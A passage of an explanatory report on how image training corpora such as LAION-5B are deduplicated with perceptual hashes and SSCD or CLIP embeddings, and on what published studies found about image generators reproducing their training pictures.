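Other recent systems aim to build indexes faster, which matters because switching to a new embedding model requires indexing the whole corpus again. *ScaleGANN* (2026) builds its index on inexpensive rented graphics processors. *NeuRoute* (2026) builds a billion-scale index in less than an hour and uses a neural network to direct each query to the right part of it. To limit running costs, *HorizANN* (2026) expands or shrinks the search system as demand changes.

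### Searching hashes by bands

Hashes are small enough to search exactly. Reading all 47 gigabytes of pHashes from memory takes a few seconds, which is fast enough for one picture but slow for thousands. To go faster, a program can split each hash into bands and keep a table for each band that lists images by their value in that band.

The program splits each hash into four bands. If two hashes differ in at most three bits, at least one band must be identical, because three differing bits can fall in at most three bands. The program therefore looks up the query's four bands, collects the images that match it in at least one, and computes the full Hamming distance only for those.

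The 16-bit hash from the earlier example, 1011 0101 1001 0010, became 1011 0100 1001 0011 after recompression. The first and third bands still match, so the program would find the copy. The mirrored version, 0001 1111 0011 1000, shares no band with the original, so the program would miss it.

Higher thresholds need more, shorter bands, which match many unrelated images by chance. The table shows the work per query for 64-bit hashes of 5.85 billion images, assuming the hashes are evenly spread.

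| Threshold | Bands | Differences allowed within a band | Hashes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 4 of 16 bits | 0 | 357,000 |
| 5 bits | 6 of 10 or 11 bits | 0 | 23 million |
| 10 bits | 11 of 5 or 6 bits | 0 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 bits | 4 of 16 bits | 2 | 49 million |

The method in the last row uses longer bands but accepts near-matches. If ten differences fall across four bands, at least one band contains two or fewer. For each band, the program looks up the band's own value, the 16 values that differ from it in one bit and the 120 that differ in two, a total of 137 look-ups. The same method works for PDQ at its recommended threshold of 30 bits. With 16 bands of 16 bits, at least one band differs by no more than one bit, and the program checks about 24 million hashes.

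Real hashes are not evenly spread, so searching for a picture on a plain white background can take much more work than the table shows. The search still returns every hash within the threshold.

### LAION's public index

Few outsiders could have built a search over all of LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues used ten machines for a week to download the images and 32 graphics processors for another week to compute the embeddings. They then compressed each embedding into 128 one-byte codes. The index took up 800 gigabytes, slightly more than the codes alone, and an eight-byte identifier per image would account for the difference. The web addresses and captions took up about another 800 gigabytes. The software read the index and this text from a solid-state drive as needed, so the server required little memory.

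LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a second index, made with a larger CLIP model. Anyone could search either index on a public web page, and programmers could send queries automatically or download the newer index and run it themselves. LAION presented the newer index as a way to look into the data behind Stable Diffusion 2, but it covered all of that model's training data and more, so a match did not prove that the model had trained on the picture.

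The software behind the service, clip-retrieval, is free and works on any image collection. It computes the embeddings, builds the index, and shows search results on a web page. According to Ecosyste.ms' *clip-retrieval*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the documentation, a consumer graphics card can process 100 million images and captions in about 20 hours. The index uses at most 4 gigabytes of memory by default, and raising that limit improves recall.

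Some of the program's other defaults don't suit a copy check. It merges repeated images in the results, which hides how often a picture occurs in the corpus. It also removes pictures that an automatic filter flags as unsafe, and it mixes an automatic rating of attractiveness into the search. An investigator looking for a plain or explicit source image would have to switch off the filter and the rating.

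The public search index for LAION-5B appears to be gone. When LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, it also took down the dataset's derivatives. A user later asked on the newer index's download page when it would be back. LAION's August 2024 announcement of Re-LAION-5B covers the links and captions but mentions no search index. The documentation for clip-retrieval still listed the address of LAION's search service in May 2025, but nobody had updated the code since April 2024. In November 2026, LAION's list of projects, *Open by default*, directed users to Re-LAION-5B and showed no replacement for the search service.

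LAION now offers the English part of LAION-5B as 467 gigabytes of links and captions to anyone who agrees to share contact details. The images themselves are harder to get. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) needed only 10,000 working pairs but had to test each link, because many images had disappeared since the original release. In 2026, the database company ClickHouse still offered 100 million of the original CLIP embeddings, less than 2 per cent of LAION-5B, with instructions for building an HNSW index.

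### Deduplicating LAION-2B

LAION removed duplicates only by web address when it built the dataset, so a picture posted on a thousand websites could appear a thousand times. Webster and colleagues set out to find these repeats with modest equipment, but LAION's own index was too slow. With the index on a solid-state drive, the search software answers about 20 queries a second, according to PyPI's *Easily computing clip embeddings and building a clip retrieval system with them*. At that rate, 2.32 billion queries would take more than three and a half years.

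They first trained small neural networks to shorten CLIP embeddings to 128 numbers. The simplest network learned to reconstruct the original embedding from the short one. Another, called SNIP, learned to keep each image close to its caption and to its nearest neighbour among 10 million other images. Both were about equally good at finding similar images, but SNIP was better at matching images with text.

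The team then grouped the shortened vectors and compressed them by product quantization. Their smallest index for the full collection used four bytes per image, or about 9 gigabytes in total. Adding an eight-byte identifier for each image brings this to 28 gigabytes, which would fit in their machine's 32 gigabytes of memory. The deduplication took several days.

A fixed distance threshold did not work on the compressed vectors. In the example above, image A's embedding is (5, 2, 1, 2) but its code stands for (5, 1, 0, 2), so the distance from A to its own code is 1.41 instead of 0. This error varies between groups because they all use the same codebooks, which fit some groups better than others. An exact copy in one group can therefore have a larger measured distance than an unrelated picture in another.

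Webster and colleagues used the error itself as the reference. An exact copy has the same code as the original, so the query is equally far from both codes. They declared *y* a duplicate of *x* if

$$\frac{|d(x,x)-d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)}<0.01$$

where *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance from the uncompressed query *x* to the stored code of *y*. In other words, a neighbour counts as a duplicate if its measured distance is within 1 per cent of the query's distance to its own code. They applied this rule only to the nearest neighbours that the index returned.

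The rule can fail in both directions, as three more images in the small example show:

| Image | Embedding | True distance from A | Code | Distance from A to the code | Duplicate under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | (5, 2, 1, 2) | 0 | 2-0 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Edited copy of A | (5, 3.1, 1, 2) | 1.10 | 3-0 | 3.16 | No |
| Different picture | (6, 0, −1, 3) | 3.16 | 2-0 | 1.41 | Yes |

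The edit moved the first piece slightly closer to another codebook entry, which changed the code and more than doubled the measured distance. The different picture has the same code as A, so the rule gives the same result for it as for an exact copy. Both errors are much less common with codebooks of 256 entries per piece than in this example.

The program went through the collection image by image. When a later image matched the current one under the rule, it joined that image's group. As a result, if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group, even if A and C are not similar enough to match directly.

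Webster and colleagues ran the process with three indexes:

| CLIP model | Compression | Bytes per image | Duplicates found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Reconstruction | 16 | 624,636,782 | 91% |
| ViT-L/14 | SNIP | 16 | 640,402,551 | 92% |
| ViT-H/14 | SNIP | 4 | 682,146,751 | 91% |

They summarize the result as roughly 700 million duplicates, or about a third of LAION-2B, though the largest of the three counts is 29 per cent.

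The researchers measured precision by checking 100,000 of the images their method had labelled as duplicates against the original, uncompressed CLIP embeddings, rather than having people judge the pictures. They chose a strict similarity cut-off for this check by looking at examples. The 91 per cent therefore mainly shows that compression preserved CLIP's similarity results. If CLIP gave two visibly different pictures nearly the same embedding, the pair would count as correct. A strict cut-off could also reject some real copies. Each CLIP model had its own cut-off, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others.

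Even by this standard, 9 per cent of 682 million is about 61 million images wrongly labelled as duplicates.

The method also misses duplicates. Webster and colleagues ran an exhaustive search for 10,000 images, and the original embeddings marked about 9,000 of them as having a near-duplicate, so a program that flagged every image in this sample would be right about 90 per cent of the time. They acknowledged that precision was high in this test because so many of the images had duplicates, and that their method should miss some duplicates in the whole collection. They aimed to find many duplicates quickly rather than all of them.

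Some of the largest groups of duplicates in a web collection appear to be placeholders rather than popular pictures. *Pre-Execution Plan Selection for Approximate Vector Search* (2026) removed 172,894 duplicates from about 7 million LAION pairs, and 147,566 of them were identical images with mostly unrelated captions. The researchers thought websites had returned this image when the real picture was unavailable. The number of duplicates in LAION therefore depends partly on when the images were downloaded.

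### When a search finds nothing

An approximate search can miss a picture that is in the index. Repeated images make this more likely because they can fill the list of results. If a popular photograph occurs 5,000 times and the program returns the top 100, an altered version of it may never appear. *Pre-Execution Plan Selection* also notes that tied images can come back in any order, so even the exact top 100 is partly arbitrary.

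Dead links and small pictures can also leave a search without usable results. *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023) searched LAION's index for satellite pictures, using 3,456 satellite images as queries and retrieving up to 100 results for each. After removing repeats, dead links and pictures smaller than 256 pixels on either side, the researchers had nothing left for 874 queries. The other queries yielded about 11 usable pictures each.

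The search may also have covered too little of the corpus. In the 2023 study that compared 8 million LAION images, researchers tested the groups of duplicates from that slice and found almost no copying by Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had deduplicated its training data. They did find copies when they searched a larger part of the dataset.

A rough calculation shows how much a failed search should lower an investigator's estimate of the chance that a picture's source is in the corpus. Suppose the estimate is 10 per cent before the search, the index covers 90 per cent of the corpus, the search returns an indexed source 90 per cent of the time, and a returned source passes the similarity threshold 70 per cent of the time. The search would then find a source that is in the corpus about 57 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 4.6 per cent.

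Coverage can matter more than the quality of the index. Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6 per cent of Stable Diffusion's training data. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the training data contained a copy of an image, finding no match in a random sample of that size would lower the chance only to 9.95 per cent, even with a perfect index and embedding.

An investigator can measure how many matches the index misses by searching with edited copies of pictures known to be in it and counting how often the originals come back. If too few come back, searching more groups or keeping a longer shortlist may help. If an exhaustive comparison with the full embeddings misses the same pictures, the embedding is the cause and a better index will not find them.

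## What happens when hashes and embeddings are run over the same collection?

Running both a hash and an embedding over a whole training collection reveals each method's errors in the pairs where the two disagree. Jasper Research, part of the AI company Jasper, did this in 2026 for *MONET* and published examples of errors from both methods.

### MONET's pipeline

The researchers began with 2.9 billion image-text pairs from nine open sources, mostly LAION's English pairs and COYO, another collection of web images. They discarded LAION and COYO pictures that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or had low automatic scores for attractiveness, leaving 91 million. The seven smaller sources, three of which consist of generated images, brought the total to about 141 million.

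| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Same web address or matching pHash, within each source | 19.7 million | 121.1 million |
| Safety filters | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| Same web address or matching pHash, across sources | 1.94 million | 116.7 million |
| SSCD cosine of at least 0.75 | 5.22 million | 111.5 million |
| Small images, stock-photo sites and watermarks | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

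Hashing and address matching account for four-fifths of the 26.9 million duplicates removed. MONET reports one combined count for the two methods, so pHash alone found fewer duplicates than the table suggests.

For the SSCD step, the program retrieved each image's 64 nearest neighbours and linked every pair that scored at least 0.75, the cut-off that SSCD's developers recommend. It then kept one image from each linked group, preferring high resolution and a high attractiveness rating. The researchers chose 64 because they found no larger group of near-duplicates. That limit probably works only because the hash had already removed most exact repeats, which would otherwise fill the list.

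The watermark filter ran after deduplication, so the program could keep a large watermarked copy of a picture and delete a smaller clean one. The filter could then delete the watermarked copy too, leaving no copy in the collection.

### What the hash missed and what it merged

MONET shows image pairs that SSCD scored as copies but pHash placed far apart. One image in each pair was a mirrored, cropped or recoloured version of the other, or had a new background or an added watermark. The pairs' Hamming distances overlapped with those of unrelated images, so no pHash threshold could have reliably separated them from unrelated images. If all of SSCD's matches were real, they would make up about a fifth of the duplicates the whole pipeline detected.

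A colour shift changes the hash only if it also makes some areas lighter or darker relative to others. Slightly altered versions of an image had similar hashes, and each group at a distance of 4 still consisted of one image with small differences in resolution or colour grading.

Hash matching also grouped unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit. One group contained patterns of horizontal stripes. Another contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background.

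The cosine transform explains both groups. If an image varies only from top to bottom, like horizontal stripes or a sky that darkens evenly, every coefficient that measures variation from left to right is zero. These make up 56 of the 64 coefficients in MONET's version of pHash. If the program computes them as exact zeros, the median is also zero and all 56 bits are 0. The brightness bit is always 1, so only seven bits can distinguish one such image from another.

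Shrinking an image for hashing turns a small object on a plain background into a dark spot a few pixels wide. Each coefficient then depends mostly on whether its wave pattern is light or dark at that spot. The hash therefore records where the object is and almost nothing about what it is, so a bee and a mug in the same place get nearly the same bits.

MONET gives no count of these false merges and no single cut-off for the hashing step, so we don't know what share of the hash's removals were mistakes. It presents SSCD as a remedy for both kinds of error, but SSCD ran on the images that remained after hashing. It could find duplicates that the hash had missed, but it could not bring back a mug that the hash had deleted as a copy of a bee.

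### SSCD and templates

SSCD's errors occur mainly with images made from a shared template. MONET shows two bar charts with the same layout but different titles and data. Their SSCD cosine similarity was 0.92, well above the threshold, while their pHashes differed by 20 bits. Another pair showed the same portrait beside two different quotations. Their SSCD similarity was 0.91 and their pHashes differed by only 4 bits, so both methods classified them as copies.

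These matches occur because SSCD was trained to ignore added text. The researchers consider the deletions harmful, since charts and quotations help a generator learn to draw text. They suggest reading the words in an image before deciding whether it is a duplicate.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, retrieves the ten training documents with the most similar embeddings for each test document, then compares the recognized text and counts matching local details. It reports that perceptual hashes are unsuitable because two scans of one page can differ enough in noise and distortion to change the hash. Hashes also separate two copies of a form that different people filled in, which the audit counts as overlap between training and test material. MONET instead treats a match between two documents from one template as an error.

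*ViCo* (2026), which describes a system that recreates charts from pictures, compared 60,000 candidate training charts with its test charts and deleted any that had the same file hash as a test chart, a pHash within 4 bits, or a CLIP similarity of at least 0.88. A CLIP threshold that low will delete some charts that merely share a layout with a test chart, but losing a few training charts does less damage than testing the system on charts it was trained on.

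### Requiring both tools to agree

MONET deleted an image if either tool matched it, so false matches from both tools added up. A stricter rule would delete an image only if both tools matched it. The table shows the result of each rule for the kinds of pairs above, with thresholds of 4 bits for pHash and 0.75 for SSCD.

| Pair | pHash distance | SSCD cosine | Copies? | If one match is enough | If both must match |
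|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and recompressed copy | 0 to 4 | High | Yes | Deletes one | Deletes one |
| Original and mirrored copy | About 32 | High | Yes | Deletes one | Keeps both |
| Bee and mug on plain backgrounds | 1 | Probably low | No | Deletes one | Keeps both |
| Two bar charts from one template | 20 | 0.92 | No | Deletes one | Keeps both |
| One portrait, two quotations | 4 | 0.91 | Partly | Deletes one | Deletes one |

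Requiring the hash and the embedding to agree keeps the charts from being wrongly flagged as duplicates, but it misses the mirrored copies that SSCD was run to find. It also doesn't correct the result for the portrait.

For *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues at Harvard (2026) ran a 144-bit pHash and SSCD separately over 43.7 million pictures cut from 983,004 scanned library books. Using pHash alone, with a threshold of 16 bits, would have reduced the collection by 22.2 per cent, and using SSCD alone, with a cosine threshold of 0.86, would have reduced it by 31.0 per cent. The researchers chose a stricter rule and merged only images that both tools had grouped together, which removed 19.6 per cent of the 28.1 million pictures left after a quality filter. Because that figure covers only the filtered pictures, it is not an exact measure of how far the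 tools agreed on the full collection.

Much of SSCD's larger reduction came from a few very large groups. One contained 824,599 printers' ornaments and another 418,436 barcodes, together about 9 per cent of everything SSCD would have removed. Like Webster and colleagues' program, this one links images in chains, so ornaments that look different can end up in the same group. Keeping one image from each group would have left only one of the 824,599 ornaments.

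Mendez and colleagues also tested several tools on 376 images that included 70 groups of duplicates. For each tool, they chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on those same images, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

| Tool | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 0.83 | 93% | 82% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.92 | 72% | 76% |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 75% | 58% |
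| pHash, 64 bits | 14 bits | 77% | 44% |
| pHash, 256 bits | 82 bits | 81% | 65% |

The hash thresholds that worked best on this sample would have been useless on the whole collection. Under the coin-toss model, a 14-bit threshold on 64-bit hashes would give each of the 43.7 million images about 150 accidental matches. The production threshold of 16 bits out of 144 is much stricter.

The search was even stricter than its stated threshold because the program split each hash into six bands of 24 bits and compared two hashes only if at least one band matched exactly. If the differing bits fall at random, a pair with 8 differences passes this test about 87 per cent of the time, but a pair with 16 differences passes only about a quarter of the time. The program also skipped bands that too many images shared. The added SSCD check protected the collection against false merges, but it could not recover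 real copies that the hash search had missed.

### How strict other pipelines are

Other recent collections rely on SSCD alone, with very different similarity thresholds. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of freely licensed pictures from Flickr and Wikimedia. Such pictures are expensive to obtain, so the researchers wanted to avoid deleting distinct ones. They inspected pairs by eye and found different poses and viewpoints above a cosine similarity of 0.90, and some visibly different images even between 0.95 and 0.9625.

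MONET, by contrast, found near-duplicates consistently above 0.75. The difference is probably due partly to the material, since Flickr users upload bursts of photographs taken seconds apart, which are almost identical but do not come from the same source picture. The teams may also have defined duplicates differently.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues settled on two rules. If a pair scores above 0.9625, they delete the image with the lower resolution. They also link all pairs that score above 0.90 and, in any connected group of five or more images, keep only the one with the highest resolution. An image that would be kept if it had only one similar image can therefore be deleted when it belongs to a larger group.

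Before running the full search, the team tried several thresholds on samples of 108,000 to 3.4 million images. Samples understate duplication because a random 1 per cent sample includes both members of a duplicate pair only once in 10,000 times, so the share of duplicates is about a hundredth of its true value. The team fitted a curve to the samples and predicted that a single threshold of 0.95 would remove 9.62 million images, whereas the two rules removed about 8.5 million.

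| Collection | Images before deduplication | Rule | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MONET* | 141 million | Same address, matching pHash, or SSCD of at least 0.75 | 19% |
| *GPIC* | 110 million | SSCD above 0.9625, or a group of five or more linked above 0.90 | 8% |
| *Institutional Books* | 28.1 million | pHash within 16 of 144 bits and SSCD of at least 0.86 | 20% |

HiDream.ai used a third design for its image generator. According to *HiDream-I1* (2025), it sorted SSCD embeddings into 16,000 groups and compared images only within each group, which removed about 20 per cent of the images. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports the same method and almost the same share for a later model. Neither paper gives the threshold for counting images as duplicates, so the 20 per cent could reflect heavy duplication or a loose threshold.

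A removal rate is hard to interpret without a measure of precision. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), which assembled pictures of Southeast Asian culture, found that perceptual hashing scored far lower than embeddings. Of the embedding models, SigLIP had a precision of 59 per cent, Nomic Embed Vision 49 per cent and CLIP 33 per cent. The researchers chose Nomic because it was faster, and it cut 1.72 million web images to 1.27 million. If the measured precision held for the full collection, about half of the 450,000 deleted images were not duplicates.

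Looser matching can also be deliberate, as in SemDeDup, which removes images with similar content to make training more efficient. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied this approach to video and removed about 30 per cent of the training data. Many of the deleted clips may have been different recordings of similar scenes.

### Does deduplication reduce copying?

Most of these teams give memorization as a reason for deduplicating, but few measured whether deduplicating reduced it. MONET, for instance, compared a model trained on the finished collection with one trained on a random sample of the raw data, scoring both on image quality and how well they followed prompts. A handful of experiments do test copying directly.

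When developing its 2022 image generator, OpenAI ran an early check for copied training images. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company used an earlier model to generate images from 50,000 training captions, sorted them by similarity to the matching training images, and inspected the closest matches. A few hundred were copies. Nearly all the copies were simple vector graphics, and every copy had many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock showing different times.

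OpenAI then grouped its images with k-means and searched for duplicates within each group. On a subset of the data, this found 85 per cent of the duplicate pairs with one grouping and 97 per cent with five different groupings combined. If the five had missed pairs independently, together they would have missed fewer than one pair in 10,000, so some pairs evidently lie far enough apart that almost any grouping separates them.

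Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the data, and human judges slightly preferred the images from a model trained on what remained. OpenAI repeated the copying test on that model and found no copies, even after comparing each output with the entire training set. Finding none in 50,000 outputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per 100,000, down from several hundred per 100,000 before deduplication. The test used one image per caption, so it would miss a copy that appears once in 500 attempts with the same caption.

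Nasr and colleagues got a smaller effect on CIFAR-10. They removed 5,275 of its 50,000 images with the free tool imagededup, at a similarity threshold of 0.85, and trained a model on the rest. In about a million generated images, the model reproduced 986 different training images, 23 per cent fewer than the 1,280 reproduced without deduplication. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the earlier one pooled the output of 16 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. The researchers expected deduplication to help much more in large web collections, where they had found a stronger link between repetition and copying. Most of the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data, although they had searched only for repeated images.

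A larger test supports that expectation. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, compares two small models built like Stable Diffusion 2.1. One was trained on data with only exact duplicates removed, and the other on data with every near-duplicate above an SSCD cosine of 0.5 removed as well. The developers then repeated Nasr and colleagues' search for groups of nearly identical outputs, using the captions of the 350,000 most-repeated training images. The second model produced a fifth as many suspected copies as the first.

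That result does not measure how well a normal threshold works. At a threshold of 0.5, SSCD also links many pictures that are only related, so the developers removed far more than copies. The count is also of suspected copies, and some may be plain images that the model draws the same way every time.

The clearest evidence comes from adding duplicates on purpose. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of its pictures between 2 and 800 times. The repeated pictures made up about a fifth of the training data, but 16,605 of the 50,000 generated images, about a third, were copies of them. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) also repeated part of CIFAR-10, and its model copied the repeated pictures while still producing new images from the rest.

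López Amado and colleagues then looked for the number of repeats at which copying begins. They added pictures to a set of 10,000, repeating each between 1 and 32 times, and generated 100,000 images. Copies appeared only for pictures that occurred about eight times or more. If the model had reproduced its training data in exact proportion, it would have output each picture with four copies about 35 times, but it never output any of them. The threshold applies to this small dataset and model, and nobody has established the equivalent for billions of images.

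If copying begins at some number of repeats, a pipeline does not need to find every duplicate pair. Leaving two copies of a picture may do little harm, but a picture with 1,000 copies still has 100 after 90 per cent are removed. This favours rules such as the one in GPIC, which is stricter with large groups than with pairs.

Deduplication cannot stop a model from memorizing a picture that occurs only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues tested 500 unusual images from the training data of Imagen, a Google model, and it reproduced three that had no duplicates. The same test on Stable Diffusion, with 10,000 unusual images, found none. López Amado and colleagues also measured memorization without generating copies, by repeatedly running the model's noise-removal step on a picture and checking whether the picture survived. Among pictures added to the training set that never appeared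 in the output, this method flagged 22 per cent of those from CIFAR-100, which resemble the rest of the set, and 88 per cent of coloured handwritten digits, which do not. It wrongly flags about 5 per cent of pictures the model never trained on.

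## How much copying have these checks found in image generators?

The two best-known studies tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model released in 2022. One found copying in 1.88 per cent of outputs, and the other found 109 copies in 175 million attempts. They differed in their prompts, how they searched the training data and what they counted as a copy.

### Random captions and real prompts

The higher figure, from Somepalli and colleagues, is the share of their 9,000 outputs whose closest match scored above 0.5 on SSCD. It includes every flagged image, and the team did not publish how many of these were real copies.

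The team drew its prompts at random from the captions of the 12 million images it searched. None of the outputs matched the picture its caption came from, so a check that compared only those pairs would have found no copying. For example, the caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel" produced an image that matched a picture captioned as a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan. The two images differed only in the painting they showed.

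The team also tested models with much smaller training sets. Generators trained on 300 and 3,000 celebrity photographs plainly copied them. A model trained on the full set of 30,000 produced similar faces but no identical ones, and its outputs were about as close to the training images as the training images were to each other. The team also generated 1,000 pictures in each of 100 categories with a model trained on ImageNet. No score passed 0.65, and the closest pairs were alike but never exact copies. The team thought they were alike because pictures in some categories, such as peacocks and bananas, all look much the same. Scores a little above 0.5 can apparently arise without copying.

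Captions from the corpus may trigger more copying than ordinary prompts, because some contain phrases closely tied to one training image. For their 2023 follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, the researchers therefore drew 100,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts for image generators, and ran them through Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared each output with about 400 million training images, roughly 40 per cent of the corpus by their estimate. About 1.2 per cent of the outputs scored above 0.5.

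Here too, the matching image could have little to do with the prompt. One user asked for a flower made of fire on a black background, and the closest training image was a picture of orchids. The researchers say 1.2 per cent is probably an underestimate because SSCD misses some copies. But they do not report how many of the flagged outputs were false matches, so the true rate could also be lower.

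### Pictures that a model can reproduce almost exactly

To find which training pictures the model could reproduce, Nasr and colleagues searched for groups of nearly identical outputs generated from the captions of the 350,000 most repeated training images. They were not measuring how often users would receive a copy.

Ordinary pixel distance was misleading here, because many different outputs had the same grey background. The researchers therefore divided each picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 16 tiles of 128 by 128. They measured the distance between each pair of corresponding tiles and kept the largest:

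$$d(a,b)=\max_{k=1,\dots,16}\ \ell_2\big(a^{(k)},b^{(k)}\big)$$

Here *a*<sup>(k)</sup> is tile *k* of picture *a*. Suppose two outputs show different small objects on the same grey background. The objects fall in two of the tiles, where the distance is 0.3, and the other 14 tiles are identical. The distance over the whole picture is √(2 × 0.3² / 16), or 0.11, below the limit of 0.15 that the researchers set for a copy. The tile distance is 0.3, so it does not match the two outputs. The drawback is that one altered tile is enough to separate two otherwise identical outputs.

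The researchers used tiles only to compare outputs with each other. They went back to the whole-image distance to compare outputs with training images, and found 94 training images within 0.15 of an output. Inspecting the 1,000 most promising outputs by eye brought the total to 109. The paper gives the number added by eye as 13, which would make the total 107, so one of its figures must be wrong.

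Of the extracted images, 58 per cent were photographs of a recognizable person, 17 per cent were products for sale, and 14 per cent were logos or posters. About a third carried a copyright notice that did not permit reuse.

The same test on Google's Imagen used only the 1,000 most repeated captions and found 23 memorized images. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion. The raw rates, 2.3 per cent of captions for Imagen and 0.03 per cent for Stable Diffusion, exaggerate the difference because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of repeated images. If all 109 of Stable Diffusion's memorized images had come from its 1,000 most repeated captions, its rate on those would have been 10.9 per cent. Their test on unusual images, in which only Imagen produced copies, is better evidence that Imagen memorizes more.

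### Copies that differ in one region

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies that a whole-image comparison misses. He started with the two million most repeated images in LAION-2B, identified with Webster and colleagues' deduplication method, and sorted the matches into three kinds. An exact copy is an output whose pixels are close to those of the training image paired with its caption. Webster used a slightly looser limit than Nasr and colleagues and removed false matches, such as textures, by hand. A retrieved copy nearly matches a different training image, which he found by searching LAION-2B with CLIP embeddings. A template copy matches only after the researcher masks the part that varies, such as the carpet in a series of furniture advertisements.

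| Model | Deduplicated corpus? | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Realistic Vision and OpenJourney copy many of the same pictures because they are modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1. Template copies survive deduplication because each variant of the carpet advertisement occurs only a few times, even though everything except the carpet may occur hundreds of times. Webster reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2 in his text, but his table lists four.

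The rows reflect different amounts of testing. Webster tried only 500 prompts on DeepFloyd IF, the most promising ones for Stable Diffusion 1, and entered about 100 prompts into Midjourney by hand. The low counts show how many prompts carried over from one model to another, and either model may have memorized other pictures that these prompts did not target. His labels also missed some clear copies that were cropped slightly differently.

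### The same 500 prompts

Webster released 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that researchers still use as a standard test of memorization. In November 2026 alone, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* and *JaRS* all used a set of 500 known prompts for that model. *JaRS* also used 219 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Studying how to detect, locate or prevent memorization requires prompts that already produce copies, so these papers' results don't measure how often a generator copies in ordinary use.

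The set also shows less copying than its size suggests. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, note that Webster labelled only 345 of the 500 prompts as producing copies, and only 86 as producing exact copies. Some prompts work only from certain random starting points, some give badly degraded images, and some reproduce a picture other than the intended one. Many prompts also lead to the same picture. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, counted 325 usable prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 but only 111 distinct images.

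Researchers also disagree about when a prompt counts as memorized. *Finding NeMo* (2024) generates ten images per prompt and classes the prompt as an exact copy if the highest SSCD score is above 0.7. When Kim and No extended the set, they accepted a prompt only if all ten images scored at least 0.5. A prompt that produces a copy in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one in ten attempts, but almost no chance of producing ten in a row.

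Some of the original pictures are no longer available. *Finding NeMo* could not obtain 16 of the 500 in 2024, and by March 2026 *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) had public target images for only 430 prompts. Most of these evaluations do not search the corpus. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* compares each output with the 500 known pictures, and Di and colleagues compared 1,500 outputs with 498. Neither comparison would detect a copy of any other training image.

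Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may also depend on a design feature that later versions dropped. The model's text input has 77 positions, and it fills the unused ones by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. In CLIP's text network, that marker's embedding summarizes the whole prompt, so a short prompt gives the model dozens of near-identical summaries. Kim and No report that every known memorized prompt was shorter than 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and that copying fell sharply when they changed the filler and masked the end marker. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different filler and makes far fewer exact copies, but its developers also deduplicated its training data, so the experiment on version 1.4 is stronger evidence for this explanation.

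### Newer generators

Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically examined two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, for memorization. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 did measure copying, but in small test models built like Stable Diffusion 2.1. Published measurements on other recent kinds of generator cover only a few models.

Autoregressive image generators build a picture from a sequence of tokens, which are small coded pieces of the image, much as a language model builds a sentence. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models trained on ImageNet. For each model, they selected the 5,000 training images it seemed most likely to have memorized, gave it part of each image, and let it complete the rest. They counted completions with an SSCD score of at least 0.75 as copies. The largest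 model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 images, RAR-XXL reproduced 36, and MAR-H reproduced 5. The same test on ImageNet images outside the training data produced no copies.

Kowalczuk and colleagues compare the 698 images with 50 extracted from a diffusion model, the same kind of generator as Stable Diffusion. That comparison overstates the difference, because Nasr and colleagues found 50 images before their first false positive and 94 or 109 in total. Nasr and colleagues also ruled out any procedure that receives the image as input. The autoregressive models received part of each image, which Nasr and colleagues would class as reconstructing an image from partial knowledge. The result shows that the largest model stored enough detail to complete hundreds of pictures, but not that a user who typed a description would receive them.

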